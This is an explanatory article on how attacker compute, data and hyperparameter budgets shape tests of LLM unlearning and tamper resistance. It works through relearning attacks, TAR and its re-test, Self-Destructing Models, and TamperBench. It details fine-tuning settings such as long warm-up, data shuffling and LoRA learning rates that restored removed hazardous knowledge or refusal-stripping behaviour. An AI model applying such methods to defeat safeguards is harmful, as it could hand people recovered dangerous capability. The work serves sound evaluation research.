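# Attacker compute, data and hyperparameter budgets in tests of unlearning robustness

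## What an attacker budget consists of

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained AI model has learned while keeping the rest. In a large language model, the text-predicting system behind chatbots, this might be somebody's private data, a copyrighted novel, or biology that would help a person build a weapon. The cleanest approach would be to take that text out of the training data and train again from scratch. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls this impractical for large models. Developers mostly give the finished model a short extra round of training instead. They use two collections of text or questions. The forget set represents the knowledge to remove, and the retain set is material on which the model should perform as well as before.

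The word "unlearning" covers two different tasks. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) uses "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, and keeps "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples illustrate. Suppose a hundred training documents explain how a toxin works, and the forget set holds ten of them. Even if those ten are perfectly untrained, the model can still explain how the toxin works because it was also trained on the other ninety. That may be enough for a privacy request, but not for safety, where the goal is a model that behaves as if it had been trained on none of the hundred.

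Tests of unlearning hazardous knowledge usually use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced this set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, so the set can be public. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Unlearning looks successful when a model's WMDP score drops towards 25% and its scores on general tests do not fall much.

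A low score after unlearning shows only that the model doesn't give the right answers when asked. The knowledge may still be in the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), with later training only suppressing it. Testers can check by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small body of text. Fine-tuning that aims to bring back removed knowledge is called a relearning attack. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on the biology part of WMDP. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, against 64.4% for the original model. Five samples can hardly have contained the answers to well over a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must have still been in the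 model.

The trouble is that fine-tuning can also teach. Given enough text and enough training, an attacker can put almost anything into a model, including things it never knew. So nearly any unlearned model will fail against some attacker and hold out against a feebler one, and "robust" on its own tells the reader nothing. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) has a bound that makes this concrete. It follows a margin, Δ, that lies far below zero after successful unlearning, and limits how far an attacker can raise it in N steps, a step being one update of the weights:

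Δ after the attack ≤ Δ before it + ηNGH + ½Lη²NH² + c

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, H caps the updates, G and L limit how sharply the margin changes as the weights change, and c is a constant. Both of the attacker's terms grow in proportion to N. A model with a large enough starting margin provably withstands a stated number of steps of a stated size, but the proof may no longer hold if the number of steps doubles.

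### Compute, data and search

An attacker budget consists of the compute and data a test allows the attacker, and the number of hyperparameter settings the attacker may try.

An attacker's compute depends on the batch size and sequence length as well as the number of training steps. Each step uses one batch of training sequences, and sequence length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thousand steps on batches of 64 documents of 2,048 tokens each put 256 times as much text through the model as a thousand steps on batches of 4 questions of 128 tokens each.

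An attack's strength also depends on which weights the attacker trains. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it, giving W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W and γ is a scaling constant. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets if the corrections are applied to all layers. It falls behind when the data exceed what the thin matrices can hold, or when the corrections are applied only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. A LoRA attack can therefore be strong or weak depending on details that are easy to leave out. In the experiments in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, full fine-tuning was the strongest attack.

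The data allowance ranges from the forget set itself, through related text such as paraphrases or a textbook on a neighbouring subject, to unrelated text. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several of these on TOFU, a benchmark of made-up authors and their biographies. The attack that combined forget and retain data recovered the most from every unlearning method, while paraphrases of the forget set recovered little. Some models looked robust when the attacker had only retain data, but most of the forgotten content returned once the attacker also had forget data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge can re-emerge even when a network trains on unrelated material. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer samples when the attack text has the same format (exam questions or running prose) as the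 text the developers used for unlearning.

The fair data allowance depends on the assumed attacker. Someone who already has a person's private record gains nothing by extracting it from a model, so a test of that threat should not give the attacker the record. An attacker seeking knowledge of a dangerous branch of biology can find many related papers in a library, so a test can fairly include such papers.

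Hyperparameter search is the part of an attacker's budget that is easiest to overlook. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps, and a trial is one complete run with one choice of them. A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model, and one that is too high wrecks it. In both cases the attack fails whether or not the unlearning is robust. Good settings also don't carry over between attack types. Thinking Machines put the best learning rate for LoRA at about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of under about a hundred steps. A tester who searches the same narrow range of learning rates for both will make one of the attackers look weaker than it is.

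A usable description of the search gives the number of trials, the ranges searched, and the rule for picking the best result. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried six learning rates across a 32-fold range, scored the model after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best of the 36 results for each attack. Picking the maximum on the same questions that supply the final score slightly overstates the attack's success, since some of the best result will be luck, but overstating is the better error for a tester who wants to know the worst case. The selection rule should also include a utility constraint, which limits how much general ability the attacked model may lose, because an attacker has little use for a model that has recovered its knowledge of virology but can no longer write coherently.

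### From steps to operations

Two conversions put attacks with different settings on one scale. The number of tokens processed is

tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length

and the training compute, in arithmetic operations, is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights. The second formula comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running a token forward through the network costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, costs about twice as much again. Two plus four gives six.

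Take an invented attack: 1,000 steps, with 32 sequences per batch and 1,024 tokens per sequence, against a model of 7 billion parameters whose developers pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens. (Pretraining is the long initial training from which a model gets most of its knowledge. The numbers are not outlandish: *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) lists OLMo-1.7-7B, a real model of about this size, with 2 trillion training tokens.)

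| | Tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial, LoRA | 33 million | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0011% |
| One trial, full fine-tuning | 33 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0016% |
| Forty trials, full fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 0.066% |
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 100% |

For full fine-tuning, the share in the last column is the attack's tokens divided by the pretraining tokens. The model's size cancels out, so the share would be the same for a model ten times as large, although the attack would cost ten times as much.

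The LoRA row is lower because the factor there is closer to four than six. An attacker who leaves the original weights fixed still has to run the text forward through them and pass the error signal back, but doesn't have to compute an update for each one. Thinking Machines calculates that this takes slightly more than two thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning.

Other corrections are smaller or easier to handle. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. It also adds up the actual lengths of the fine-tuning examples. For short exam questions, multiplying the number of examples by the maximum sequence length would badly overstate the token count. The formula also omits the compute that attention uses to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with sequence length.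 On Kaplan and colleagues' figures, the missing share is about the sequence length divided by twelve times the model's width, or about 2% for 1,024 tokens and a width of 4,096.

Hyperparameter search affects the attacker's total compute more than any of these factors. LoRA reduces compute by a third, while running forty trials multiplies it by forty. A paper that reports the number of steps in its best run but not how many runs preceded it omits most of the compute used.

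### Is the knowledge still there, or is it cheap to restore?

Deeb and Roger distinguish two purposes that a fine-tuning test can serve. It can show whether the information is still in the weights, or it can measure how large a budget an attacker needs to make the model useful again.

One definition of removing information requires that the weights carry no trace of which answer was true. For example, suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the other year had been the true one, the unlearned model's weights should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero, so nobody could do better than guessing by studying the weights. This definition doesn't involve an attacker or a budget. Fine-tuning is used only to measure whether information remains, and a tester can make that measurement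 more sensitive with plenty of steps and a wide hyperparameter search. The main restriction is that the attack text must not give away the answers, because the model could then learn them from the text and the test would no longer measure what was left in the weights.

A test of how much an attacker would need to spend should assume that the attacker wants the model to have the knowledge, whether the model retained it or relearned it. The test can therefore teach the model the material, and may use the forget set if such an attacker could get hold of it. The compute and the number of trials should match what the attacker could plausibly manage. The resources needed to restore the knowledge mean little until they are compared with those needed to teach the same material to a reference model, a comparable model that never trained on it. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time as a test of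 removal for much the same reason. Without a reliable baseline, recovery after some number of steps can't show whether the information was hidden or gone.

The budget an attacker needs can be high when the information is still in the weights and low when it is gone. Some defences aim to slow fine-tuning, which could raise the required budget without removing anything from the weights. A model may also have lost a phone number completely, yet training on one sentence that contains it will put it back. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require full removal, since making the information hard enough to reach might be enough. They still prefer to aim for removal because testers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach.

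### Budgets that are too small and too large

A tester whose attack budget is too small can pass a model that only hides the knowledge. The attack might have stopped too early, used the wrong learning rate, or been limited to retain data when a real attacker would have more. Even a well-run attack that recovers nothing is hard to interpret. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran one fixed, modest relearning attack on versions of Llama-3.1-8B that different methods had unlearned on WMDP. A version made with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal signals on hazardous text, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Several others regained about one point or less, some because they had collapsed and were bad at everything, and others because unlearning had hardly changed them and they had little to regain. Ranking the methods by how few points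 they regained would have put both groups ahead of RMU.

Too large a budget has the opposite effect: the attack teaches the model the knowledge again, and the tester fails a model that had really lost it. Feng and colleagues showed how easily this can happen by fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from the TOFU benchmark. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known the benchmark's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions still rose significantly, although the training questions were not supposed to reveal those answers. The model had presumably learned regularities in how the questions were written. If it had been an unlearned model, a tester would have counted the gain as recovered knowledge.

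A budget can be too large in this sense even if it is tiny compared with pretraining. An answer key to 1,300 four-option questions takes 2,600 bits. By Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, ordinary text carries about one bit per token that a model could memorise, so the hypothetical attack above, at 0.0016% of pretraining, could deliver up to 33 million bits if no text repeats. Limiting the attacker to LoRA doesn't help much. Even the lowest-rank adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model have about 3 million parameters, and earlier work suggests that networks can store around two bits in each. The test is protected because most of the bits in the training text have nothing to do with the answers, which depends on the choice of text.

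Feng and colleagues propose that testers disclose an "injection budget", a cap on how much information the attack may put into the model, though they admit that the available ways of measuring it are crude. If a tester wants to know whether the knowledge is still in the model, it is probably more practical to restrict the attack data strictly and be generous with the rest of the budget. More steps and more trials make the test less likely to miss hidden knowledge, and the model can learn little from the extra training as long as the attack text contains neither the answers nor clues to them. If the tester instead wants to estimate the resources an attack requires, teaching the model is a legitimate part of the attack, and the estimate should include the resources it uses.

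## Tamper-resistant training and its re-test: attackers listed in advance

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and fine-tune them, so the developer can only make relearning attacks harder, and only before release. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to do this by attacking the model during training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), runs a short relearning attack, measures the result, and adjusts the original weights so that a similar attack will do worse. They therefore needed two attacker budgets, one for the practice attacks in training and one for the attacks in the final test.

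The paper justifies the test budget by comparing it with the compute needed for pretraining. An attacker who could use a significant fraction of that compute could train a model with no safeguards, so the defence only has to hold against attackers with much less, "such as fine-tuning for 500 steps". The argument is reasonable, but it supports a limit far above 500 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that 1,000 steps of one such attack take about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations. At that rate, 500 steps take roughly 0.0005% of the compute needed to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. An attacker could use a thousand times as much and still need only about half a percent of the pretraining compute.

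### An attack inside the training loop

TAR begins with ordinary unlearning. Tamirisa's team took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and pushed its internal signals on hazardous text towards random vectors. This alone brought the model's score on the biosecurity part of WMDP down to 27.3%, but relearning attacks raised it again to 61.6% on average. The second stage is what distinguishes TAR. It repeats the following loop 750 times:

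1. Fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At regular points along the way, for example every fourth step, test the attacked model on hazardous text that the attacker did not train on. The model does well if it spreads its next-word predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary, which amounts to pure guessing.
3. At each of those points, calculate how the weights should change to make the predictions more even.
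4. Throw the attacked model away and apply those changes to the weights as they stood before the attack, along with other changes that preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set.

There is an approximation in the last step. An exact calculation would trace how each starting weight influences 64 updates in a row, which is far too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights, θ′ = θ + attack′(θ), and assumes that a small change in the starting point θ carries over unchanged to the end point θ′. A correction calculated after the attack can then go straight onto the weights from before it. The whole objective is to minimise

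λ₁ · (average guessing loss after an attack) + λ₂ · (retain loss before any attack)

where the two λ's set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 lowered the average biosecurity score after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on general knowledge fell from 62.5% to 54.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. The resulting model had a huge loss in the first few steps of an attack and a low one soon afterwards. This met the objective, but a real attacker would only have had to keep training. They then used an objective based on how evenly the model spreads its predictions, and the loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

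For biosecurity, there are six practice attackers. Each trains all the weights for 64 steps, with batches of 64 sequences, using AdamW, a standard optimizer (the rule that turns an error signal into a weight update). They differ only in learning rate and data. The learning rate is either 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵ and applies in full from the first step. The data is either one of two collections of biology text or retain text followed by hazardous text.

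The choice of 64 steps for each practice attack is a compromise between protection and compute. In trials with practice attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, the longer ones gave protection that lasted further into a 1,000-step attack. But 750 rounds of 64 steps add up to 48,000 attack steps, almost a hundred times as many as a single attack in the final test. Doubling the practice length would double the attack steps in all 750 rounds, whereas an attacker only has to lengthen one attack.

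### The 26 attackers

The final test had 26 attackers for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity, where the team lacked good hazardous text outside the model's training data. Each attacker ran for 500 steps by default. The attackers differed in optimizer, learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size, data, and whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA. The results below are WMDP accuracies in percent, and the scores after attack are averages over all the attackers for that subject. RMU, the signal-scrambling method from the previous section, is included for comparison.

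| | Original model | RMU before attack | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

On these figures TAR was a large advance. The attacks undid nearly all of RMU's unlearning but left TAR close to the 25% expected from random guessing, although TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10.6 percentage points on average. The defence also generalised to some extent. The test attacks were about eight times as long as the practice attacks, several used different optimizers, and two used hazardous text that was not used in training.

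It generalised less well to some other attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues report "varying robustness" against LoRA attacks and against some learning rates outside the training range, which they attribute to the method's sensitivity to the attackers used in training. Of the three learning rates tested, only 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower training rate, was absent from training. The LoRA attackers used the same rates as full fine-tuning. By Thinking Machines' rule of thumb, LoRA does best at about ten times those rates, so these attackers were probably badly tuned, but robustness to them still varied.

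According to the paper, the team fixed many of the attackers early on and added others when they found attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. One of the added attacks, which mixed hazardous text with retain text, raised an earlier version's biosecurity score back to 58.7%. After the team added a similar 64-step attack to the practice set, the 500-step attack raised the score to only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attackers dropped from 44.9% to 35.2%. The practice attack used the two kinds of text in the opposite order from the 500-step attack, so the model had learned to resist a little more than the exact attack it practiced on.

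Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch such vulnerabilities, and they expect that future work could easily fix the remaining ones. Another reading is that the model resisted this attack because someone had thought of it and included something like it in training. A defender who keeps patching until the model resists every listed attack will score well on that list, whether or not the model resists attacks that nobody thought of.

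### The re-test

Qi and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model that the TAR team had released. According to them, the TAR paper at that time claimed resistance to 28 attackers and to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Their own attacks ran for 1,000 steps, well within that limit, and used only fine-tuning, the one kind of attack the paper claimed TAR could stop.

| | Practice attackers in TAR | TAR's final test | Re-test |
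|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 64 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵ | the same, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Warm-up | none | none or 30 steps | none, 30 or 100 steps |
| Weights trained | all | all, or LoRA | all, or LoRA |
| Data | hazardous; retain then hazardous | the same kinds, retain only, or unseen hazardous text | hazardous or retain only |

Their smallest change was to vary the order of the training text. They reran three of the TAR team's own attacks five times each, using the team's code. The original paper had reported no recovery for two of these attacks and partial recovery, to about 45%, for the third. Those figures fell within the range of the new results. But the best of the five runs passed 60% for every attack, not far below the model's score of about 70% before unlearning, so an attacker who failed once might have succeeded by trying again.

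The attacks also became more stable and generally more successful when Qi and colleagues replaced the TAR team's training code with the standard Hugging Face trainer.

The most informative change was to the learning-rate schedule. One of the original attackers used 30 steps of warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs gradually from near zero, and then a constant rate. This attack worked only some of the time. With 100 steps of warm-up and a gradual decline afterwards, it recovered most of the model's accuracy every time. Both versions used about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

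Qi and colleagues found this schedule by looking at why the original attacks failed. In the first few steps the error signal was enormous and the loss rose sharply, and they suspect that these updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. A gentler start avoids the spike. If they are right, TAR had made the model unstable under the settings that most attackers on the list used, but had not made the knowledge unrecoverable.

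Two details in the TAR paper fit this explanation. The defence had trouble with a learning rate it had not been trained against, and that rate was the lowest on the list, so the attack started gently. Where TAR kept hazardous knowledge down after an attack, the attacked model also did badly on general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues rightly argue that keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem, but a damaged model shows only that the attack failed with those settings. The instability would also mean that the 26 attackers were much less varied than they look, because changing the batch size or the optimizer adds little to a test if nearly every attack fails for the same reason in its first few steps.

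### Was the knowledge still there?

The re-test also provides evidence about whether TAR removed anything. Qi and colleagues ran the gentler schedule on the retain set alone, and most of the biosecurity accuracy again came back. The TAR team's list included attackers with only retain data, so the attack succeeded by combining a familiar dataset with a different schedule.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the information had probably never left the model, since training on text without it was unlikely to have put it back. The retain set may still contain some of that information, because it consists of biology-related documents that a language model labelled as something other than cellular biology, and such labels are sometimes wrong. But 1,000 steps with batches of 64 go through its 42,426 documents only about one and a half times. So little exposure to mostly irrelevant text seems unlikely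 to teach a model the answers to specialised questions on dangerous pathogens. Running the same attack on a reference model would have settled the question, but neither team had one.

Testers could recover supposedly erased knowledge from an earlier release of the TAR model without any fine-tuning. The model scored at chance when testers put the WMDP questions in the usual format and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's chat format and read its written answers, it got more than 45% right. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to their retain data, which contained a significant amount of the material they wanted to remove, so training had preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to erase. They cleaned the data and released a second version, on which switching to the chat format no longer worked.

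The re-test above used that second version, which also often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 74.4% for the original model. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 21.1%, against 54.7% for the original. The TAR paper had measured general ability in this setting with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which the loss was only about ten points. A defence can cause an acceptable loss on one benchmark and leave the model close to useless on another. This matters for interpreting the robustness result because damaging a model is an easy way to make it hard to train.

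The same study found a similar weakness in RepNoise, a defence from Rosati and colleagues that aims to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. The original evaluation used the attack data in a fixed order. With shuffling, the most successful of five runs made the model about as harmful as one with no defence at two of the three learning rates.

### The reply

In a revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They confirm that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depends on the order of the data. They report that their own tests missed this because a fault in the data-loading software overrode their random seeds, so the test attackers went through the text only in orders already used in training.

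They still defend the result at 500 steps, reporting that with the fault corrected, the attacker's loss stays high for that long across different orders and against nearly all the attackers. They report the revised scores, shown in the results table above, as averages over three random seeds. They add that a model trained against 64-step attacks has generalised well if it withstands several hundred steps. In the abstract, they now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps of fine-tuning".

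This answer is fair on the shuffling but weaker on the schedule. The revised list has no warm-up longer than 30 steps, and all of the re-test's attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so the long warm-up at 500 steps remains untested. This gap hardly matters to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. If the defence does hold for 500 steps but fails by 1,000, the attacker needs only about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ more operations, a tiny fraction of the compute used in pretraining.

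### What a list can measure

Qi and colleagues object both to the TAR paper's choice of attackers and to its averaging of their results. In the version they examined, 20 of the 28 biosecurity attackers used the same fine-tuning attack on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which was already known to break the defence, and an average gives those two very little weight. If two of 26 attackers bring a model back to 65% and the other 24 leave it at 28%, the average is below 31%. That looks like a success, but anyone who uses one of the two effective attacks can still break the defence. The maximum is the relevant number for an attacker who can try several attacks and keep the best result, though the average does give a developer some idea of how often a careless attacker would fail.

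They base their recommendations on the failures they found. Testers should repeat each attack with several random seeds and report the worst outcome for the defence. They should also use well-tested training code and measure side effects on a broad set of benchmarks. Anyone who claims that a model has unlearned something should check that the knowledge doesn't come back when the question format changes or after training on unrelated text. To claim robustness, testers need to use adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who has studied how the particular defence works.

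A defender can't list an adaptive attack in advance. Qi and colleagues thought of the long warm-up because they had seen the explosion in the early steps of TAR, and it might have made no difference against another defence. Automated search over settings can find some of these attacks without any insight into the defence, but only within the ranges the tester sets.

The re-test stayed within the limits that the TAR team had set, and used fewer steps than they had claimed TAR could withstand. Defenders could still object that this standard is impossible to meet, because a determined critic will always find one more setting. They would have a point. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the attack onerous. Qi and colleagues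 compare a good claim to the rating of a burglary-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools. Such a modest rating is still useful, provided that the testers have tried everything an expert could do with those tools.

Few published defences come with a claim of that kind. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats an observation from Casper and colleagues' review of the field that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside red teams (researchers who attack other people's defences) put the state of the art at several hundred. TAR closely fits this pattern. Its developers first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, outsiders broke the model with 1,000, and the developers now claim resistance to 500.

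Some of the gap may come from reporting, since outside teams look for the attack that works and defenders have tended to report an average. Steps are also a poor unit for comparing papers that use different batch sizes and sequence lengths. Neither seems enough to explain a difference of ten times or more. More likely, defenders unintentionally stop looking for new attacks once their defence holds against the ones they have.

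Even the figure of several hundred steps applies only to fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists other ways to alter a published model, including pruning some of its weights and merging it with another model, and concludes that current safeguards typically fail across that range.

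## Letting the attacker search for settings: fifty trials in 2022, forty in 2026

A tester can set a range of settings and a number of trials, then let a search program look for the attack that works best against the model, instead of listing attackers one by one as the TAR team did. *Self-Destructing Models* (Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) used this approach before TAR and gave its attacker fifty trials. TamperBench, the 2026 benchmark from Hossain and colleagues, allows forty for almost every kind of attack.

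### Making the harmful use cost more

Mitchell and Henderson's team wanted to publish models that help with their intended task but not with a harmful one. They aimed for models so hard to adapt to the harmful task that an attacker would rather train one from scratch. They didn't try to make the harmful task impossible, since anyone with enough data and compute can train a model for it.

This makes robustness a difference between two costs, and the paper defines it for two situations. If the attacker has only n examples, the advantage of the published model is

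advantage(n) = best score from the published model − best score from a randomly initialised model

where both models train on the same n examples, and "best" means the best over all the fine-tuning procedures the attacker tries. If data is plentiful, even a random model learns the task eventually, so the advantage lies in the compute saved:

saving(p) = cost of reaching score p from random weights − cost of reaching p from the published weights

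A perfect defence reduces these differences to zero or below. The number of procedures the attacker tries represents the attacker's resources. Mitchell and colleagues list the number of hyperparameter settings searched as a possible measure of compute, alongside arithmetic operations, training steps and hours. Their experiment measures only the first difference, and they leave the compute saving to future work.

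The small experiment used BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and short professional biographies. The desired task was identifying a person's profession, and the harmful task was identifying their gender. The team replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random model passed 90% accuracy after ten examples and pretraining offered almost no advantage for a defence to remove. Their defence, MLAC (meta-learned adversarial censoring), trains the model against simulated attacks, as TAR later did.

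The attacker received a limited number of labelled biographies and fifty trials. A search program chose the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps, and which of the model's intermediate layers to freeze, using the results of earlier trials to propose new settings. The team ran the search six times with different random seeds and different samples of biographies. Repeating the search gives a confidence interval for the best result of fifty trials, which is more informative than a single best result from three hundred.

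The limit on examples applied only to the attacker's training text. The attacker could compare trials on the entire evaluation set, which was also used to compute the final score. A real attacker with twenty labelled examples would have to hold some back to compare settings, and would often choose badly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore say this arrangement heavily favours the attacker. A defence that holds when the attacker can always identify the best run should also hold when the attacker has to guess.

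After the attack, the MLAC model performed almost the same as the random one on gender identification at every data size tested. The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't list accuracies by size. Adversarial censoring, an older method that tries to remove the information without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect at any size. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps during MLAC training was enough for near-random performance, although the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps. The MLAC model could still identify professions well, but the defence had trained it on that task, so this is weak evidence that it would remain useful in general.

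The design of the comparison holds up better today than the result. The random model gets the same fifty trials and the same access to the evaluation set, so most of the inflation in scores from choosing settings on test data should cancel out when the models are compared. The result covers only one two-way classification on a tiny model, and the later history of TAR is a reason for caution about defences that train against simulated attacks. Mitchell and colleagues ask for tests with larger models and stronger attackers.

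### Forty trials for each attack

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine attacks: full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data, the same two on harmless data, fine-tuning in another language, three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, and an embedding attack, which does not change the weights. For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, they used the search program Optuna to run forty trials per model, for a total of 320 per model.

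The embedding attack got no search because a single run took about three hours on an A100, a data-centre processor. That is roughly what forty trials of a fine-tuning attack took. One fine-tuning trial therefore cost four or five minutes, and all eight searches against one model cost about a day on one processor. (These figures and the scores below come from the paper's first version. A revised version uses more attack data.)

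TamperBench's experiments test refusal safeguards and include no unlearned models. The main measure is StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how far a model complies with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers are. A model that refuses still has its knowledge, so the attacker only needs to change its behaviour. In the first version, the harmful fine-tuning attacks used just 64 examples. The scores therefore don't show how much training would restore knowledge that a model has lost.

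The procedure carries over to unlearning tests. A tester could keep the search, the limit on lost ability and the worst-case reporting, and replace StrongREJECT with WMDP accuracy. The one complication is that the attack text may contain the missing facts. In that case, changing the number of training steps also changes how much the attack teaches the model, and the tester would have to run the same search on a reference model to separate new learning from recovered knowledge.

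Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. According to the paper, the worst-case score (the highest across all nine attacks) exceeded 0.68 for every model and 0.77 for every model with more than a billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. The paper reports that two of these defences, Triplet and TAR, reduced harmfulness after attack.

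| | Average over malicious attacks | Worst case | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.77 | 0.88 | 44% |
| Triplet | 0.52 | 0.87 | 44% |
| TAR | not stated | 0.67 | 16% |

The post-attack scores for the defended models are calculated from the reductions that Hossain and colleagues report. TAR's 0.67 is below the minimum they give for all models, so one of their figures must be slightly wrong, and the claim about models over a billion parameters can't include TAR.

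Triplet greatly lowers the average but hardly changes the worst case. Hossain and colleagues read the average partly as a sign of how much computation an attacker would spend trying different attacks before one works. On that reading, Triplet makes the search longer, but a complete search takes only about a day. TAR is the only defence in the table that makes the best attack noticeably weaker, but it had already badly damaged the model before any attack. Eight points of the model's loss on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test, came from failing to answer in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

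### General ability as part of the budget

TamperBench counts the most harmful of the forty trials only if the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy falls by no more than 10% from its level before the attack. This utility constraint is as much a part of the attacker's budget as the number of trials.

When Hossain and colleagues loosened the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, with double-digit increases for three Qwen3 models and for Triplet. Some of Triplet's apparent protection therefore depended on a strict limit. With no limit, the search could select models that were no longer useful. For example, full fine-tuning of the defended model ReFAT cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to 0% at the settings with the highest StrongREJECT score.

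The right limit on lost general ability depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs help with one biological procedure may not care if the model forgets law and history, and would accept a loss larger than 10%. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attack can succeed without preserving general ability, but they use the limit to stop the search from finding models that merely look harmful on the safety measure. Reporting results at several limits, as they do, is better than defending a single one.

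The limit is also hard to measure. To save compute, the team used 140 MMLU-Pro questions. A model with 44% accuracy answers about 62 of them correctly, so losing a tenth of its accuracy means about six fewer correct answers. The sampling error is also about six questions, or four percentage points. Among forty trials, some that did more damage than the limit allows will therefore pass by luck, and some that did less will fail.

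The wording does not make fully clear whether "10%" means a tenth of the original accuracy or ten percentage points. For most models the difference only makes the limit tighter or looser, but for TAR it determines whether there is a limit at all. The defended model answers about 22 of the 140 questions correctly, so a tenth of its accuracy is about two questions. A drop of ten percentage points would take it to 6%, below the 10% expected from random guessing on questions with ten options.

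The attacker is also weaker than forty trials suggests, because Optuna maximises only the StrongREJECT score and the team applies the MMLU-Pro limit afterwards. If the most harmful settings also damage the model's abilities, the search will keep returning to them and use up trials that can't count. A search that penalised lost ability from the start would probably find stronger attacks within the limit in the same forty trials.

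### What the best of n trials measures

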